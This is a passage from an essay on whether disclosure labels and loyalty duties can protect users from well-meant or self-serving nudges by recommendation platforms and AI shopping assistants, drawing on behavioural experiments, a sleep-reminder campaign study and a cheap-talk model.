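The wording of a disclosure may matter too. In a University of Pennsylvania summary of 87 tests, transparency helped in 38% of cases and made no difference in 60%. The only type of disclosure with a significant positive effect was an explanation of how the nudge works.

*Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people accepted a default more often when the disclosure was voluntary than when it was legally mandated. The mandated version used convoluted legal language, so plain wording might reduce the difference. But a law requiring labels could make people trust a friendly explanation less.

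If a label does weaken a nudge, the reason matters. Someone who ignores a health reminder because she dislikes being told what to do may miss out on its benefit. But the man who turns the war news back on has used the label as its supporters intended.

These results are reassuring about good nudges but worrying about bad ones. The American Marketing Association's article raises the question of how anyone can protect consumers from harmful defaults if disclosure doesn't reduce their effect. Labeling a well-meant choice may have little downside, but the label is a weak safeguard if the company is wrong about what is good for people.

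### When the adviser gains too

A platform may earn money from helping someone, much as a doctor may receive a fee for recommending a drug trial. Research on such conflicts of interest has found that disclosure can backfire.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins, using advice from someone with better information. Estimators earned money for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) recounts that these advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate, so they earned less than they would have without the disclosure. An experiment with Pittsburgh house prices had similar results.

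One explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned the other person. They may also exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the other person to discount their advice.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public and paired each adviser with a chooser, who had to pick one of two lotteries. One lottery was clearly better, but some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 53% of choosers took it if the adviser did not disclose the conflict of interest, and 81% took it if the adviser did. Choosers trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt uncomfortable turning it down.

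*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a similar result from a ferry. Passengers who had filled in a survey could take $5 or enter a lottery worth less on average. Without advice, 8% chose the lottery, and 20% did when the man running the survey suggested it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, the figure rose to 42%.

This pressure should be weak with a feed, since few people would feel embarrassed about disappointing one. It could be stronger with a friendly assistant that mentions its commission. In one of the lottery experiments, having a third party disclose the conflict of interest cut compliance from 84% to 52%, so a notice from the app store might work better than one from the assistant.

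Moral licensing could be the bigger problem for platforms because it affects the people who design the system. A team that has disclosed the company's interest in longer viewing may feel freer to pursue that interest. This is only a possibility, since the experiments involved individual advisers rather than design teams.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias in some cases, such as when people can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. In real life, bias is often unintentional. For example, an employee who sees people spend longer in the app after a "well-being" update can sincerely conclude that they like it.

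Even a well-designed disclosure may change little. In a field experiment that Sah describes, the Cleveland Clinic sent patients letters before their appointments about their doctors' payments from industry. Afterward, 57% of the patients knew about the payments, but the letters had no significant effect on trust or on missed appointments.

Disclosure may do more good through its effect on advisers. Sah found that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put clients first and worsened advice where norms favored profit. Disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest so that they have nothing to disclose. The evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, but a federal law had little effect on average payments to doctors.

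### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Good intentions don't guarantee a benefit, as Luo and colleagues found with a late-night campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded videos urging viewers to go to bed. The Chinese platform that ran it has over 400 million daily users. For a random 10% of users, the ranking system added a small bonus to these videos' scores until the user had received one reminder.

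The paper appeared in 2026, but the campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who weren't. About 18.5% of the eligible users received a reminder, as did 2.3% of the ineligible users.

The rises of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in overall use are averages that include the many eligible users who never got a reminder. The researchers estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who got a reminder because of the bonus. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eligible group, though the effect on overall use had faded.

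Luo and colleagues call the mechanism "forced exploration". A system that underestimates how much a viewer likes celebrity videos rarely shows her any, so she has few chances to correct it, and her occasional reactions are too weak a signal to change her feed. The bonus broke this cycle by producing a reaction that the system could learn from, and the system retained what it learned after the campaign ended.

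The changes in people's feeds fit this account. The share of recommendations for games, which are popular with viewers of celebrity videos, was about 3.9% larger than in the comparison group, while the share for books was 2.4% smaller. Both shifts continued after the bonus ended. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same. The researchers can't fully rule out that the videos simply made people like the platform more.

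The campaign didn't reduce late-night use, its stated aim. That doesn't prove it harmed anyone, because the researchers didn't measure well-being, and some viewers may have enjoyed the better-matched videos. But a label reading "We're showing you this to help you sleep" would have misled people about the result, even though it described the intention correctly.

The platform also had other reasons to run the campaign. It wanted a better public image and a chance to study its ranking system, and it earns money when people use the app more. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could use similar campaigns to discover hidden preferences, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the goal of well-being.

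### What "chosen for your benefit" claims

To justify a label such as "Chosen for your benefit", someone has to measure the benefit. The company usually chooses the measure, and it has a reason to prefer one that rises with its revenue, such as clicks, over one that may not, such as hours of sleep.

Whether a choice benefits the person also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 70% of people are glad to have seen the museum's photo, 50% are glad to have seen the argument, and 85% would have been glad to put the phone down. The photo is better for them than the argument but worse than putting the phone down. A platform that compares posts only with other posts won't find out that stopping was better. To learn that, it would have to end some sessions early at random and ask people about it the next day.

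A choice that profits the company may still benefit the person, since people may return to an app because it serves them well. Cases where the two interests conflict are more revealing. In the earlier shoe example, the assistant's provider earned a smaller commission on the €70 pair. If the assistant keeps recommending the cheaper pair when both would suit the shopper, that is some evidence that it puts her first. The provider could publish how often the assistant makes such recommendations.

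The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model in 1982 that shows how much such a label can convey. In the model, a sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the model to study AI advice, and notes that a platform's objectives may correlate with users' welfare without matching it exactly.

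Let ω be how good an item is for the woman, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She wants to give the item attention equal to ω. The platform wants her to give it a little more, ω + *b*. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and she knows this. Suppose also that each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the attention she gives and the attention that side wants her to give.

The platform then can't credibly tell her the exact value, because she would expect it to exaggerate. The most it can convey is two grades, such as a label and no label, and the dividing line falls at

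$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b = 0.3.$$

Labeled items are worth 0.65 to her on average and unlabeled ones 0.15. For an item worth exactly 0.3, the platform wants her to give 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so labeling the item or not is equally good for the platform. The platform therefore labels everything above 0.3, including many items that are worth less to her than the average item. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the cutoff falls to zero, so every item gets the label and it carries no information.

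Real platforms are more complicated than the model, and few users know anything like *b*. But in the model, disclosing *b* and reducing *b* are separate possible remedies. Disclosing it helps her interpret the label correctly, while reducing it makes the label more informative and the choices better for her.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to reduce the conflict itself by giving companies a duty of loyalty. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose requiring companies that collect people's data to act in those people's best interests. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) contains a model law meant as an alternative to privacy rules that rely on notices and consent. The law combines a general "best interests" rule against self-dealing with more specific duties. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*,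 by Hartzog and Richards, lists personalization and influencing among the areas that need specific rules.

The table compares what each duty would do in three of the cases above.

| Case | Duty to disclose | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant prefers shoes that pay a higher commission | The shopper learns about the commission and has to decide what to make of it | The provider may not favor the shoes for that reason |
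| Platform hides war news to help a man sleep | He can object and turn the news back on | Possibly nothing, if the platform reasonably believes that he is better off |
| Sleep reminder increases late-night use | Viewers learn what the platform intended | The platform may have to check the result and stop if it is bad for them |

When a company's interests conflict with a user's, loyalty protects her better than a label does, because she doesn't have to notice the label or know how far to discount the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues likewise warn that disclosure shouldn't replace efforts to eliminate conflicts of interest. But a loyal company can still be wrong about what a user wants, and then she needs to know what it has done.

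Critics object that loyalty duties are vague, won't work for platforms with huge numbers of users, and conflict with corporate law, according to *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*. Vagueness is a particular problem for well-meant choices. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* explains that lawmakers would define "best interests" to include the collective good as well as the individual's. A platform could then cite the collective good to justify steering people in ways they would reject for themselves.

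A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce without some disclosure. A regulator would need to know what the system optimizes and what happened to people who received the supposedly helpful items, and the platform holds most of that information. The regulator would need much more detail than the woman scrolling at one in the morning, for whom a sentence and a way to turn the feature off could be enough.
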